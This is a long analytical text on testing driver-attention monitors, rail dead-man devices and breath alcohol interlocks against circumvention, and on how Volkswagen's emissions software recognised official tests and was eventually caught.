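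The averages may even overstate how well the monitors performed. In some runs, the researchers eliminated alerts from the steering-based systems altogether, but a run without an alert could count for at most ten minutes, however long the attack might have kept working.

Three of the four cars allowed longer inattention at night than during the day when the researchers were trying to deceive them. AAA attributes this to practice, since the simpler conditions showed no such difference and one of the camera systems did better at night. That is probably right, but night runs always followed day runs, so the effects of practice and darkness can't be fully separated. If practice is the explanation, owners who use the same car every day could deceive it for longer than the researchers did.

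AAA's drivers always stopped at the first alert, so the test could not show how the cars would have responded to someone who ignored the alerts. AAA also tested just two cars of each kind, so some of the gap may come from the makers' choice of time limits rather than the sensors. Each researcher developed a strategy for each car, and AAA withheld the details for safety reasons. This was responsible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers tried equally hard in all four cars.

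The Hyundai also shows why a single run can mislead. In AAA's tests without deception, the delay before its alert varied from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. *Car and Driver*'s figure of 91 seconds for a Hyundai falls within that range, and another run might have made the car look much better or slightly worse. The Tesla's delay was consistent, at 37 to 39 seconds.

Consumer Reports has since compared 17 systems using somewhat different criteria and ranked Ford's BlueCruise first, whereas IIHS rated it poor overall. The NTSB's stand-in test, published in 2026, is closer to adversarial testing because investigators set out to reproduce a suspected failure. This is an efficient way to look for weaknesses, but it finds them only after someone has been hurt.

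### Two error rates from biometric testing

Laboratories that test fingerprint and face sensors count two kinds of error. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, in slightly simplified wording:

> Attack acceptance rate = attacks with one type of artefact that the system classes as genuine ÷ all attacks with that type

> False rejection rate = genuine presentations that the system classes as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

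The standard calls these rates the "attack presentation classification error rate" and the "bona fide presentation classification error rate". A type of artefact, which the standard calls a "species", is a group of objects that testers make in the same way, such as printed photographs of different faces.

Successful attacks on a driver monitor are harder to count because the system assesses the driver continuously. An auditor has to divide the drive into intervals, for example of 60 seconds, and decide how to score those in which the camera cannot read the driver's face. If the automation continues without an alert during such an interval, the auditor should count it as a successful attack, since that is the outcome the driver wanted.

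Testers calculate the attack rate separately for each type of artefact because an average across types can hide a complete failure. ISO/IEC gives an example in which testers present ten types to each of two systems, 100 times per type. System 1 detects every attack with nine types and none with the tenth, so it averages 90%. System 2 detects 85% of attacks with each type, so its average is lower even though no type defeats it completely.

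| | Average acceptance | Worst type |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10% | 100% |
| System 2 | 15% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average but is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get through every time. Drivers share tricks online, so they would learn about it quickly. The ranking reverses if something prevents attackers from using the tenth type. This could happen with cars if the artefact were hard to make and a regulator stopped its only seller, as NHTSA tried to do with the Autopilot Buddy. If the artefact were a household object, regulators could do very little.

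For this reason, the standard also defines a rate for the most successful artefact type within a given attack potential. An auditor could then report one rate for attacks by a persistent owner and another, presumably higher, for attacks by a laboratory.

The FIDO Alliance, which certifies technology for signing in without passwords, sets pass marks in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021). A sensor may accept up to 15% of impostor attacks at the first level of certification and up to 7% at the second. Its false rejection rate must also be below 5% at the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, which makes it harder to pass by chance.

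Even allowing 7% of attempts to succeed would be rather lenient for a car if drivers could keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Phones limit this problem by requiring a PIN after several failures. In a car, a lockout after five failed attempts would similarly reduce the chance to about 30% per drive. An audit should therefore test the lockout together with the sensor.

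### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an attack has a true success rate of p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
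|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is approximately 3 ÷ n for n above about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the bound from 5% to 1% takes about five times as many trials, and one successful attack raises the number required for a 5% bound from 59 to 93.

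The bound also applies to each type of attack separately. If an auditor tries ten types of artefact six times each and none succeeds, the success rate for any one type could still be as high as 39%. Pooling the trials as "0 out of 60" gives a bound of 5%, but this can understate the risk because a driver would choose the type that works best. A 5% bound for every type requires 590 trials. At five minutes each, that is about 49 hours of driving for one software version in one set of conditions.

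Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. If an attack depends heavily on the shape of the tester's face, 60 trials by four testers may give little more information than four trials, for which the bound is 53%. Varying the testers, artefacts and lighting is more useful than repeating the same run. ISO/IEC also notes that the uncertainty depends on how many artefacts and individuals a test includes.

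The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that testers tried, however many trials they run. The formula works for a random sample from a known population, but nobody can list every possible artefact, and attackers do not choose at random. ISO/IEC estimates that testers could define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from current materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to a new material. Similarly, if printed photographs fail to fool a driver monitor in 299 trials, an auditor can say that photographs of that kind probably work less than 1% of the time, but has learned almost nothing about masks.

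A different laboratory might get a different rate for the same artefact, because the tester's skill matters so much. According to the standard, these rates are not necessarily reproducible. This makes rankings based on adversarial tests less reliable than those based on fixed tests like IIHS's, although adversarial tests are better for finding a particular car's faults.

### Catching more attackers means more false alarms

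An auditor has to measure false alarms on the same software and settings used for the attacks. Neither Consumer Reports nor AAA reported how often the cars it tested alerted attentive drivers.

Four drivers sued Hyundai in a federal court in California on 16 September 2026, according to Richards (2026), in *Hyundai sold vehicles with defective driver monitoring cameras*. They allege that the infrared camera in five model lines wrongly reports distraction, and that repeated warnings under cruise control can lead to an emergency stop in traffic. Capriel (2026), writing for Law360, also describes claims of loud alerts and cruise control that switches itself off. The causes they allege include glasses, hats, slight head movements, seating height and sun glare.

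No court has ruled on these allegations, but some of the details are specific enough to test. One plaintiff, who says he needs glasses to drive legally, claims that the warnings stopped when he took his glasses off and came back when he put them on again. According to the complaint, Hyundai sent its service centres a bulletin in January 2025 acknowledging that the camera struggles with certain glasses, seating positions and sun angles. The complaint also includes dozens of drivers' reports to NHTSA, but these can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many hours other owners drove without trouble.

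Hyundai's owner's manuals warn of similar limits. *Hyundai Forward Attention Warning Systems Cause Lawsuit* reproduces a list that includes thick glasses, heavy eye make-up, masks, eye patches, narrowed eyes and drivers who are "too tall or short". According to the same list, the system may also misrecognise a picture or a mannequin. If both the manual and the complaint are right, the monitor can reject a real driver in glasses and also mistake a picture or mannequin for a person. Adjusting the strictness of a given detector reduces one of these errors but increases the other, while a better detector could reduce both.

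The evidence on lighting is more encouraging. In AAA's tests without deception, the infrared cameras worked about as well at night as by day. Low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed alerts when drivers kept their heads up but looked down, and had no significant effect when they turned their heads. But the tests measured missed or late detections in two cars with four drivers, so they provide little evidence about false alarms or a wider range of faces.

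An average false-alarm rate can hide a badly affected group, just as an average attack rate can hide one effective artefact. Here is an invented monitor at three settings, tested on a group in which one driver in ten wears thick glasses:

| Setting | Attacks accepted, worst artefact | False alerts per 100 hours, all drivers | False alerts per 100 hours, thick glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 1 | 6 |
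| Medium | 15% | 4 | 30 |
| Strict | 5% | 12 | 110 |

At the strict setting, the average is about one false alert every eight hours, which many people would accept. But drivers with thick glasses get more than one an hour, while everyone else gets about one every 90 hours. An auditor who recruited only people without glasses would call the strict setting excellent. The EU's spot check would not reveal the problem either, because its drivers normally wear no glasses.

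In *Presentation Attack Detection*, Busch (2024), who convenes the ISO working group responsible for the standard, recommends stating the false rejection rate at a fixed attack acceptance rate, such as 5%. He advises against the equal error rate, which is measured at the setting where both errors are equally common. A carmaker is unlikely to use that setting, so the figure would not describe the car on the road. For monitors, an auditor could fix the acceptance rate for the worst artefact and report the false alerts per hour for each group of drivers. For the invented monitor above, the auditor would report both 12 and 110 at an acceptance rate of 5%.

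A false alarm that only sounds a chime is annoying, but one that stops the car on a motorway could cause a crash. A maker can reduce this risk by requiring more evidence before each stronger response, but this also gives an attacker more time. The right compromise depends on speed and traffic, and the published tests provide very little data for choosing it.

False alarms can also give drivers an understandable reason to fool the monitor. According to Richards, the complaint says that Hyundai drivers cannot switch the camera off while using cruise control. A driver who gets repeated warnings while watching the road may look for a trick to stop them. If the trick works, it also removes the protection when that driver really is distracted. A very strict monitor could therefore protect fewer people than a slightly more lenient one.

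### Retesting, and keeping some attacks secret

After an auditor reports a successful attack, the maker's quickest fix may be to teach the software to recognise that particular artefact, without stopping similar ones. A retest should therefore include the original attack, several variations of it and attacks on other sensors. It should also repeat the false-alarm test with attentive drivers, because adding liveness detection or tightening a limit can increase false alarms. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

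Withholding some attacks from the maker helps distinguish a narrow fix from a general one. Suppose an auditor finds 20 variations of an attack, each of which works about 60% of the time, and gives the maker ten of them. After the update, the disclosed variations work 5% of the time. If the withheld ones also drop to about 5%, the maker has probably fixed the underlying weakness. If they still work 55% of the time, the software has learned to recognise only the ten disclosed variations.

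The auditor can use each secret set of attacks only once for this purpose, because a maker that has received the set can train the software on it. The auditor therefore has to budget for new attacks in every round.

If the attacks are kept secret, a maker cannot easily challenge a failure that it is not allowed to see, and a careless or biased auditor would be hard to catch. A second laboratory could hold the full record and repeat the unpublished attacks if the maker disputes the result. The public report can still give the class of attack, the attacker's budget, the number of trials and both error rates, without instructions that a driver could follow.

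## Operator monitors in trains, trucks and alcohol interlocks

Railways monitored their drivers long before cars had cabin cameras. The classic device is the dead-man's handle or pedal, which stops the train when the driver releases it. It senses only force, and investigators of several accidents found that a sleeping or dying driver can still apply that force. Alcohol interlocks instead test a driver's breath before the engine will start, and a laboratory that tests one to the US specifications must try a written list of attacks on it.

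### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official investigation report, concludes that a medical condition very probably incapacitated the driver soon after he left the station, and that the train stayed at full power.

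The driver could show that he was in control by holding a foot pedal in its central position or by keeping a handle twisted. Requiring the central position was a sensible precaution, because too much or too little pressure on the pedal would trigger the emergency brakes, but the driver could use the handle alone.

To find out whether an unconscious driver could have held the pedal, investigators recruited three police volunteers who matched the dead driver's height and weight. The volunteers played a sleeping or incapacitated driver in a simulator while two synchronised cameras filmed them. The weight of their legs alone could keep the pedal set. Investigators repeated some of the scenarios in the rear cab of a moving train and got the same result. A limp hand could also keep the handle twisted, though not reliably.

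This test looked for people who satisfy the sensor without trying, whereas most tests of driver monitors use people who deliberately misbehave. The result depended on the volunteers' build, and the test would probably have missed the problem if they had all been of average weight.

The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the fault for 14 years. One of its instructors reported in November 1988 that the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The manufacturer replied two years later that it could not reproduce the effect, then accepted in 1991 that a heavy driver's legs could theoretically hold the pedal down. More letters and risk assessments followed, but nobody corrected the fault. The manufacturer's solicitors later argued that it is impossible to design a pedal without limitations and that the specification had not required one. They may be right about pedals, and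 that is a good reason to add a different kind of check.

Investigators also found signs of deliberate circumvention. Some drivers knew, directly or by hearsay, of colleagues who wedged the pedal in position. The team examined a random sample of 29 cars and found wear marks consistent with wedging in all of them. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. They found no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever wedged the pedal. The marks show that wedging had spread across the fleet, which interviews alone could not have established. They don't show how many drivers did it, since a few people could mark many trains over the years.

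### Why the devices kept passing their checks

The Waterfall pedal worked correctly when investigators tested it after the accident, and it had passed its routine checks. Drivers tried it at the start of each day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until a light came on. These checks confirmed that the pedal responded to a foot, but nobody measured the force needed to keep it set. Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others and found that a pedal stayed set under roughly half the force needed to set it. The design specified no minimum holding force.

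On 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven people. *Sandilands junction* (2017), the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that the driver had probably lost awareness of his task and may have fallen asleep for a moment. He had needed to do very little for about 49 seconds before the curve.

The tram's dead-man's device was a handle that the driver had to press down. If he let go, a warning would sound for four seconds and then the brakes would come on. The device worked when investigators tested it, and they found no sign of tampering, so he must have kept pressing while unaware of where he was. According to RAIB, the weight of a person's arm is sometimes enough to hold the handle down.

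Before the accident, London Trams, which maintained the vehicles, tested the device only when a driver reported a fault. Afterwards it began scheduled tests of the holding force and found six devices that took too little force to hold down. There were no reports of the brakes failing when a driver let go. All six would therefore have passed a test that only checked whether letting go applied the brakes, even though they were the easiest for an unconscious driver to hold down.

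Earlier accidents had already exposed this weakness on railways. After a 1983 derailment at Paddington, in London, investigators found that an unconscious driver could keep the safety pedal pressed, according to RAIB. In 2013, a train overturned in the Bronx, New York, after its driver reportedly fell asleep, and its safety device also passed a test afterwards.

### Asking the driver to respond

A vigilance device requires the driver to perform an action instead of applying steady force. After a set time, it shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver has not responded. Modern versions count working the controls as a response and adjust their timing to the train's speed.

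The train at Waterfall had no vigilance device. It overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. A study for the public inquiry concluded that the type of device already fitted to some intercity trains would have slowed the train in time. But only the task-linked, speed-sensitive type could complete its cycle in under 60 seconds, and a train at 117 km/h covers nearly 2 km in a minute. On another stretch of track, the danger could develop faster than the shortest cycle. The NSW Ministry of Transport therefore did not accept vigilance control as a completely reliable substitute for the pedal.

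A vigilance device is also less effective when the driver is awake but not paying attention. Someone who presses a button hundreds of times a week may come to do it by habit, though Waterfall provides no evidence either way. If habit is a problem, prompting more often would make it worse, although it would detect an unconscious driver sooner. Counting the driver's use of the controls as a response reduces the number of prompts, but this is less useful in a car with partial automation, where the software does most of the driving.

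The inquiry's recommendations included automatic train protection, which slows a speeding train whatever state the driver is in. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), by Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, still listed two of the 177 recommendations as open 13 years after the inquiry reported. Some of the "closed" ones still depended on unfinished programmes.

### A camera in the tram cab

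After Sandilands, RAIB recommended that British tram operators look for a system that could detect inattention and respond automatically. Croydon installed Seeing Machines' Guardian camera in October 2017. Stewart (2020), writing for Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says Croydon's system sounds an alarm and then vibrates the seat when the camera detects that a driver is inattentive or that their eyes are closing.

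Guardian does not apply the brakes. London Trams and the operator, Tram Operations Ltd, considered automatic braking but dropped the idea on Seeing Machines' advice. Guardian had no safety integrity rating, a formal measure of how dependable a safety function is, so they did not think they could get the combined system certified. They also worried about false alarms. A tram driver in a city centre may look to the side for a long time because of pedestrians, which the camera cannot always distinguish from distraction. Sudden braking is itself dangerous on a tram. According to the operator, emergency braking after driver errors was the greatest contributor to passenger harm on its network.

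Croydon instead fitted automatic braking at 13 high-risk places. Beacons on the track trigger the brakes if a tram exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater. This protects passengers at a dangerous curve even if the camera misses a sleeping driver, but it does not protect pedestrians elsewhere on the line. Drivers cannot fool the system by faking attention, because it does not measure attention.

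The camera's alerts reach the operator almost immediately, through a data processing centre in Arizona. The operator has used them to map places where drivers tend to get tired or distracted, and to redesign shifts. The numbers fell sharply:

| Period | Fatigue events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to February 2019 | 382 | 35 |
| April 2019 to January 2020 | 167 | 17 |

These are the operator's own figures, and there was no comparison group. Better shifts may well explain the fall, but drivers could also have learned what sets off the camera. Stewart gives no estimate of how many episodes the camera missed. The operator also reported no safety incidents after an alert, which is encouraging but covers only the episodes the camera caught.

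Even so, the camera detected far more than the operator's staff, who had identified just 13 cases of a driver being tired or inattentive between January 2012 and the accident. The two counts are not equivalent, because the camera's includes brief eye closures that no colleague would see and may include false alarms. But drivers had also kept quiet about being tired. Of the 59 who answered RAIB's questionnaire, 38 said they had felt fatigued while driving a tram. Only eight had ever reported themselves unfit for work because they were tired, and one had pretended to be ill instead.

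### What an employer wants from the alerts

A private owner who fools a monitor usually answers to nobody unless there is a crash. An employee who covers a camera can lose their job, and the employer has good reason to investigate because it pays for damage and delays. Supervision therefore makes simple circumvention riskier for truck and mine-vehicle drivers than for private car owners.

The employer's interests do not always favour safety, though. A driver may trigger an alert through carelessness or because the shifts are too long. Changing the shifts is expensive, so an employer could blame individual drivers instead, which would give them more reason to defeat the camera. In Croydon, 48 of the 59 drivers told RAIB that the roster was a cause of fatigue. Some drivers there had already braked late for the Sandilands curve and not reported it, mainly because they feared the consequences.

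An employer or its client also controls much of the evidence. Transport for London audited the tram operator's fatigue management in June 2017, but RAIB received the audit only after publishing its own report that December, and had to add it in an update (RAIB (2018)).

Having a person review the alerts helps only if that person can act on them. The train at Waterfall carried a guard who could have applied the emergency brakes, but he had not been trained to recognise a speeding train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. A reviewer in another country who sees a truck driver's eyes close needs to be able to call someone with the authority to take the driver off the road.

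Croydon's results do not show how well cameras work in trucks or mines, where routes, shifts and supervision are different. A haulage firm that pays its drivers by the trip, for example, may respond differently to the same alert. A convincing evaluation would compare similar sites with and without cameras and measure fatigue independently, because a count of the camera's own alerts leaves out the fatigue it misses.

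### Six attacks on an alcohol interlock

All US states have laws providing for interlocks as a sanction for drink-driving. NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013) sets out how to test them, including six attacks that the laboratory tries five times each:

| Class of attack | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Bypassing the device electrically | The log records an engine start without a breath test |
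| Starting the engine without the starter motor | The same |
| Supplying unwarmed air that is not breath | The engine does not start |
| Supplying warmed air that is not breath | The engine does not start |
| Cooling a sample that contains alcohol | The engine does not start |
| Filtering a sample that contains alcohol | The engine does not start |

The first two tests require only a log, presumably because a device that measures breath cannot easily stop someone from bypassing it. This is a realistic standard, since some attacks will succeed and the log ensures that they are recorded.

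If all five circumvention attempts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The specifications require 20 trials at each alcohol level to test accuracy on normal samples, so the laboratory collects less evidence on circumvention than on accuracy.

Manufacturers complained that the last four attacks were out of date. Consumer Safety Technology, which makes interlocks, told NHTSA that these attacks had been a persistent problem in the early programmes, and that 38 states already used devices that require a particular breath pattern, such as humming while blowing. Intoximeters, another manufacturer, wanted tests of whether people could beat these newer defences.

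NHTSA declined, saying that the technology was changing too fast and that it did not want to dictate designs. It kept the four old tests, but if a device has a feature to ensure that the driver is the one blowing, the laboratory can instead test how that feature operates with an alcohol-free sample. This is a poor substitute because it does not require anyone to try to defeat the feature. NHTSA could have asked testers to try to beat whatever defence a device had, within a fixed budget, without dictating its design.

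To limit false rejections, the specifications require that the device never block an alcohol-free sample in 20 trials and that it let the car start after a smoker's breath or a sample containing acetone. The device must also be ready within three minutes, a limit NHTSA describes as consistent with, though not identical to, the European standard (EN 50436).

All of this is voluntary. States decide which devices to accept, and manufacturers certify their own. NHTSA's web page on alcohol-testing devices, *Model Specifications*, still lists only interlock documents from 2013 and 2015, so the attack list is more than a decade old.

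### Retests, logs and the service centre

A sober friend could blow into the device and then walk away, so the specifications require another sample five to seven minutes after the engine starts. The friend would have to come along for the drive, and any trick that takes preparation would have to be repeated on the road. A failed retest does not have to stop the engine, but the device must record it and tell the driver to seek service. If the driver switches off the engine after the device requests a retest, the car must not start again without a service call.

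Retests may distract drivers, and NHTSA originally said that drivers should pull over to take them. LifeSafer, another manufacturer, replied that interlocks perform between 500,000 and more than a million retests a day, that drivers take 99% of them while moving, and that this caused little distraction. NHTSA remained concerned but had little crash data, and left the question to the states.

The log must record every attempt to start the car, the alcohol reading, and any circumvention or tampering. After the tests, the laboratory downloads the log and compares it with what the testers did. It then disconnects and reconnects the power and downloads the log again to check that no data has been lost. Physical seals show whether someone has disconnected the device.

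Someone still has to interpret the log entries. In one of NHTSA's example logs, the device warns at 20:16 that a breath sample is too cool, then accepts an alcohol-free one at 22:05. The heading labels the first sample as filtered, but without it a reader would have to judge whether the driver had tried to cheat and then waited to sober up, or had just blown incorrectly.

In the standard test, the device signals that it needs service after 30 days and stops the car from starting if the driver does not have the device serviced within the next seven days. During the service, a technician can download the log and check the seals. These logs could be good field evidence of how often people try to cheat, but the specifications contain no provision for states to combine or publish them.

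### What could work in a private car

Some of these practices need only a better test, while others need someone with power over the driver.

| Practice | What it relies on | Use in a private car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a limp or sleeping driver | Volunteers of varied build | Works as it is |
| Measuring how little input satisfies a sensor | Access to the sensor and a stated limit | Works at approval; harder after sale |
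| Checking the log against known attacks | Access to the log | Works if the maker provides access |
| Asking for a fresh response during the drive | A prompt that does not distract | Works in part |
| Reviewing each driver's log | An employer, a court or a state agency | Mostly does not work |
| Refusing to start until a service visit | A driver who must keep the device | Very hard to justify |

The simulated unconscious driver is the easiest test to adopt. Testers could rest a relaxed hand on a touch-sensitive wheel, or slump in the seat with their face towards the camera, and time how long the automation stayed engaged. They would need people of different heights and weights, as at Waterfall. The test requires no secrecy because it does not teach anyone how to fool the system.

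Testing the log would be almost as easy. A car that cannot prevent an attack could still record that its sensors disagreed, and an approval laboratory could check that the record survives a loss of power. But no service centre reads a private owner's log every month, and the EU's privacy rules limit what the car may keep. A count of suspicious events, stored in the car without images, would reveal less about the driver than video but would be harder to interpret.

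The service lockout depends most on the court. A convicted driver accepts it because the alternative may be not driving at all, but a car buyer can complain, sell the car or choose another brand. False alarms would also do much more harm. If a monitor mistook thick glasses for an attack and disabled the automation until a dealer had inspected the car, an attentive driver could lose a day's work. A carmaker would need a very low false-alarm rate to justify such a strong penalty.

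## How emissions software recognised the test and how it was caught

Drivers can fool a monitoring system, but a manufacturer can also fool the examiner. The best-documented example is Volkswagen, which sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars came from model years 2009 to 2016, so the software went undetected for years while every model passed its approval tests.

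### A test with a published script

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health, so regulators limit how much a car may emit per kilometre. To check that a car meets the limit, a laboratory puts it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed profile, which gives the required speed at every moment. The US profile FTP-75 imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The laboratory also controls the temperature and the condition of the car.

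Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software behind the emissions scandal in *How They Did It* (2017). They explain that regulators standardise and publish the test conditions so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly. But a manufacturer that knows these conditions can program the engine to behave differently on any trip that does not match them.

A single cue can be enough for emissions software to behave differently in a test than on the road. In the early 1990s, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, and General Motors' Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture when it was on. The richer mixture cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

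### How the engine software ruled out a test

Volkswagen's software combined several cues. Bosch, a parts supplier, made the engine's control unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set the values that determined what the code did. In the version that Contag and colleagues describe in most detail, the software worked in four steps:

1. When the engine started, it checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Ordinary trips easily met these conditions too.
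2. It measured the distance driven and the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compared these figures with an upper and a lower curve for each official test.
4. Once the car had strayed outside the curves for every test, it switched to its road settings.

The comparison in the third step has this form:

> A trip still matches test k if Lₖ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uₖ(t) at every moment so far.

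Here d(t) is the distance covered after t seconds, and Lₖ and Uₖ are the lower and upper limits for that test. Suppose the limits after ten minutes are 4.5 and 5.5 km (these figures are invented). A car on a motorway will have covered about 18 km and a car in a traffic jam perhaps 2 km, so neither is on that test. A car on the road that happens to have covered 5 km stays in test mode and pollutes less for a while.

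This version treated every trip as a test until the evidence ruled one out. This default suited a cheat because Volkswagen could lose its approval if a car used the road settings during a test, while using the test settings on the road only increased wear and fuel consumption.

The wear became a problem in 2012, according to a US Department of Justice statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as part of its guilty plea. Parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They reversed the default, so that cars started with the road settings and changed when the software recognised a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, because nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Contag and colleagues found such a check in software dated December 2014, apparently for the Volkswagen Passat. It ruled out certain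 tests if the wheel stayed more than 20° from straight ahead for about a second.

The software changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust it recirculated, depending on whether it detected a test. Recirculating exhaust reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. In Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines, the software changed the dose of a urea solution that breaks down NOx in the exhaust. A smaller dose on the road allowed a smaller tank, more room in the boot and longer intervals between services, which made the cars easier to sell.

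### Three cars on American roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The project was cheap. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers carried in the car. They drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one of the cars, Car B, nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, tested two of the cars on rollers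 in its own laboratory.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx treatment | Storage catalyst | Urea | Urea |
| NOx on the five routes | 15–35 times the limit | 5–20 times the limit | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |
| NOx on rollers, official cycle | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | Not tested |

On these figures, Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers. The university later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). US officials often say that Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, slightly more than the highest multiple of the limit given here.

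The study ruled out several innocent explanations. The researchers found no fault codes in any of the three cars, and the cars had too few miles on them for worn catalysts to be likely. A cold engine normally emits more NOx, but the official cycle includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have lowered the road results. Car C stayed within the limit on most routes, so neither the portable equipment nor American traffic could explain the results for the other two.

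Car B even met the emissions limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. An auditor who had tested it only on those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

Thompson and colleagues rightly limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating. As Car C's result on the mountain road shows, a car can emit many times the limit without proof that its software recognised a test.

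### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. CARB and the EPA asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran more tests themselves. According to the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen supervisors decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate.

In October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference, and the company offered repairs. Employees described a software update from around that time as an improvement to the cars, but it also added the steering-wheel check that made the defeat device more precise, so a regulator who accepted the update as a remedy would have approved a more precise defeat device.

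The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for further concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day. An employee ignored the script and revealed at the meeting that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers. Volkswagen admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

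Measurements made the company's explanations less and less believable, but the power to refuse approval forced the issue.

### Reading the code

Contag and colleagues wanted to know how the software worked and how many versions contained it. They collected firmware images (copies of the software in an engine's control unit) from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines. They also used Bosch documents that circulate among those enthusiasts. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but the key parts matched the code.

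Their tool, CurveDiff, examines the code without running it. It looks for places where the software reads two curves at the same point in time and compares the distance driven with both. It then checks whether a known official test fits between the curves. A match is hard for a maker to explain away, because the curves show which test the software was checking for.

| Stage | Firmware images |
|---|---|
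| Submitted to the tool | 963 |
| Analysed successfully | 924 |
| Contained a potential defeat device | 406 |
| Had at least one test profile switched on | 333 |

The 406 images are 44% of those analysed, but the share of Volkswagen's diesel cars with the device may differ, because the images were not a random sample and the researchers did not know how many cars used each one. In 247 images, they also confirmed automatically that the result of the software's test detection changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. In the 73 images with every profile switched off, the code was present but could not recognise a test. An auditor should still report such code, because a maker could activate it by changing a few values in an update.

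The tool took less than two minutes per image on average, far less than a test on rollers. But it can find only the kind of defeat device it was built to find, and it would miss the one the same researchers discovered by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car's software had two sets of rules for cleaning its NOx catalyst, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules applied only for the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, roughly the length of an official test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published their analysis.

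A timer like Fiat's relies only on the test being short. It could also work against the IIHS routine, because testers restart the car before each run. A monitor that was strict only for the first half hour after a restart would be strict in every run. There is no sign that any maker has done this, but a few runs after an hour of driving would be an inexpensive check.

Researchers can also find evidence without access to the code. Köhl (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, reports that his team monitored an Audi A7 in everyday use and concluded that the car probably contained a defeat device. He adds that Audi later confirmed the suspicion.

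Each kind of evidence answered a different question:

| Evidence | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Road and roller measurements | Two cars emitted far more on the road than in the test | The cause |
| Volkswagen's admissions | The cars contained a defeat device | Details of how it worked |
| Code analysis | Which cues it used and which software versions contained it | Who had approved it, and why |
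| Emails and accounts of meetings | Supervisors knew its purpose | Whether other makers did the same |

### What the law calls a defeat device

US law begins with a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any design element that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear in order to switch or adjust the emission controls. Makers may use one, but must describe and justify it when they apply for approval. It becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective under conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet in normal use, unless an exception applies. There are four exceptions:

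- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than is necessary to start the engine.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles.

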